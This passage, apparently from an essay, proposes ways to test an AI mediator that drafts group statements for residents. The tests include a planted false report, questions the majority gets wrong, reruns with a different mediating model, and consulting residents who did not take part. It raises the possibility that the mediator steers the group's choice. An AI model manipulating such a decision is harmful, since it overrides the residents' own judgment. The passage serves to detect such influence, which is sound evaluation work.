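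The questions should include some that most people initially get wrong, because a system that only strengthens the majority view would do well on the others. Researchers could also give each resident a different piece of evidence, so that the group can find the answer only by combining the pieces. Or they could give one resident a false report and check whether its claims appear in the group statement.

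For a value question, such as which streets the lorries should use, researchers can still test the factual beliefs behind people's preferences, such as how much noise each route would bring. They can check whether participants can state the other side's strongest objection in terms that side accepts, and whether they still support the statement weeks later, after reading the original opinions. They can also rerun the process with a different mediating model or differently worded drafts. If the same residents with the same opinions endorse a different route, the mediator has influenced the choice.

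Another test is to ask residents who did not take part. If those living on the chosen route reject the statement for reasons it doesn't cover, that is evidence against the result, whatever the participants thought.
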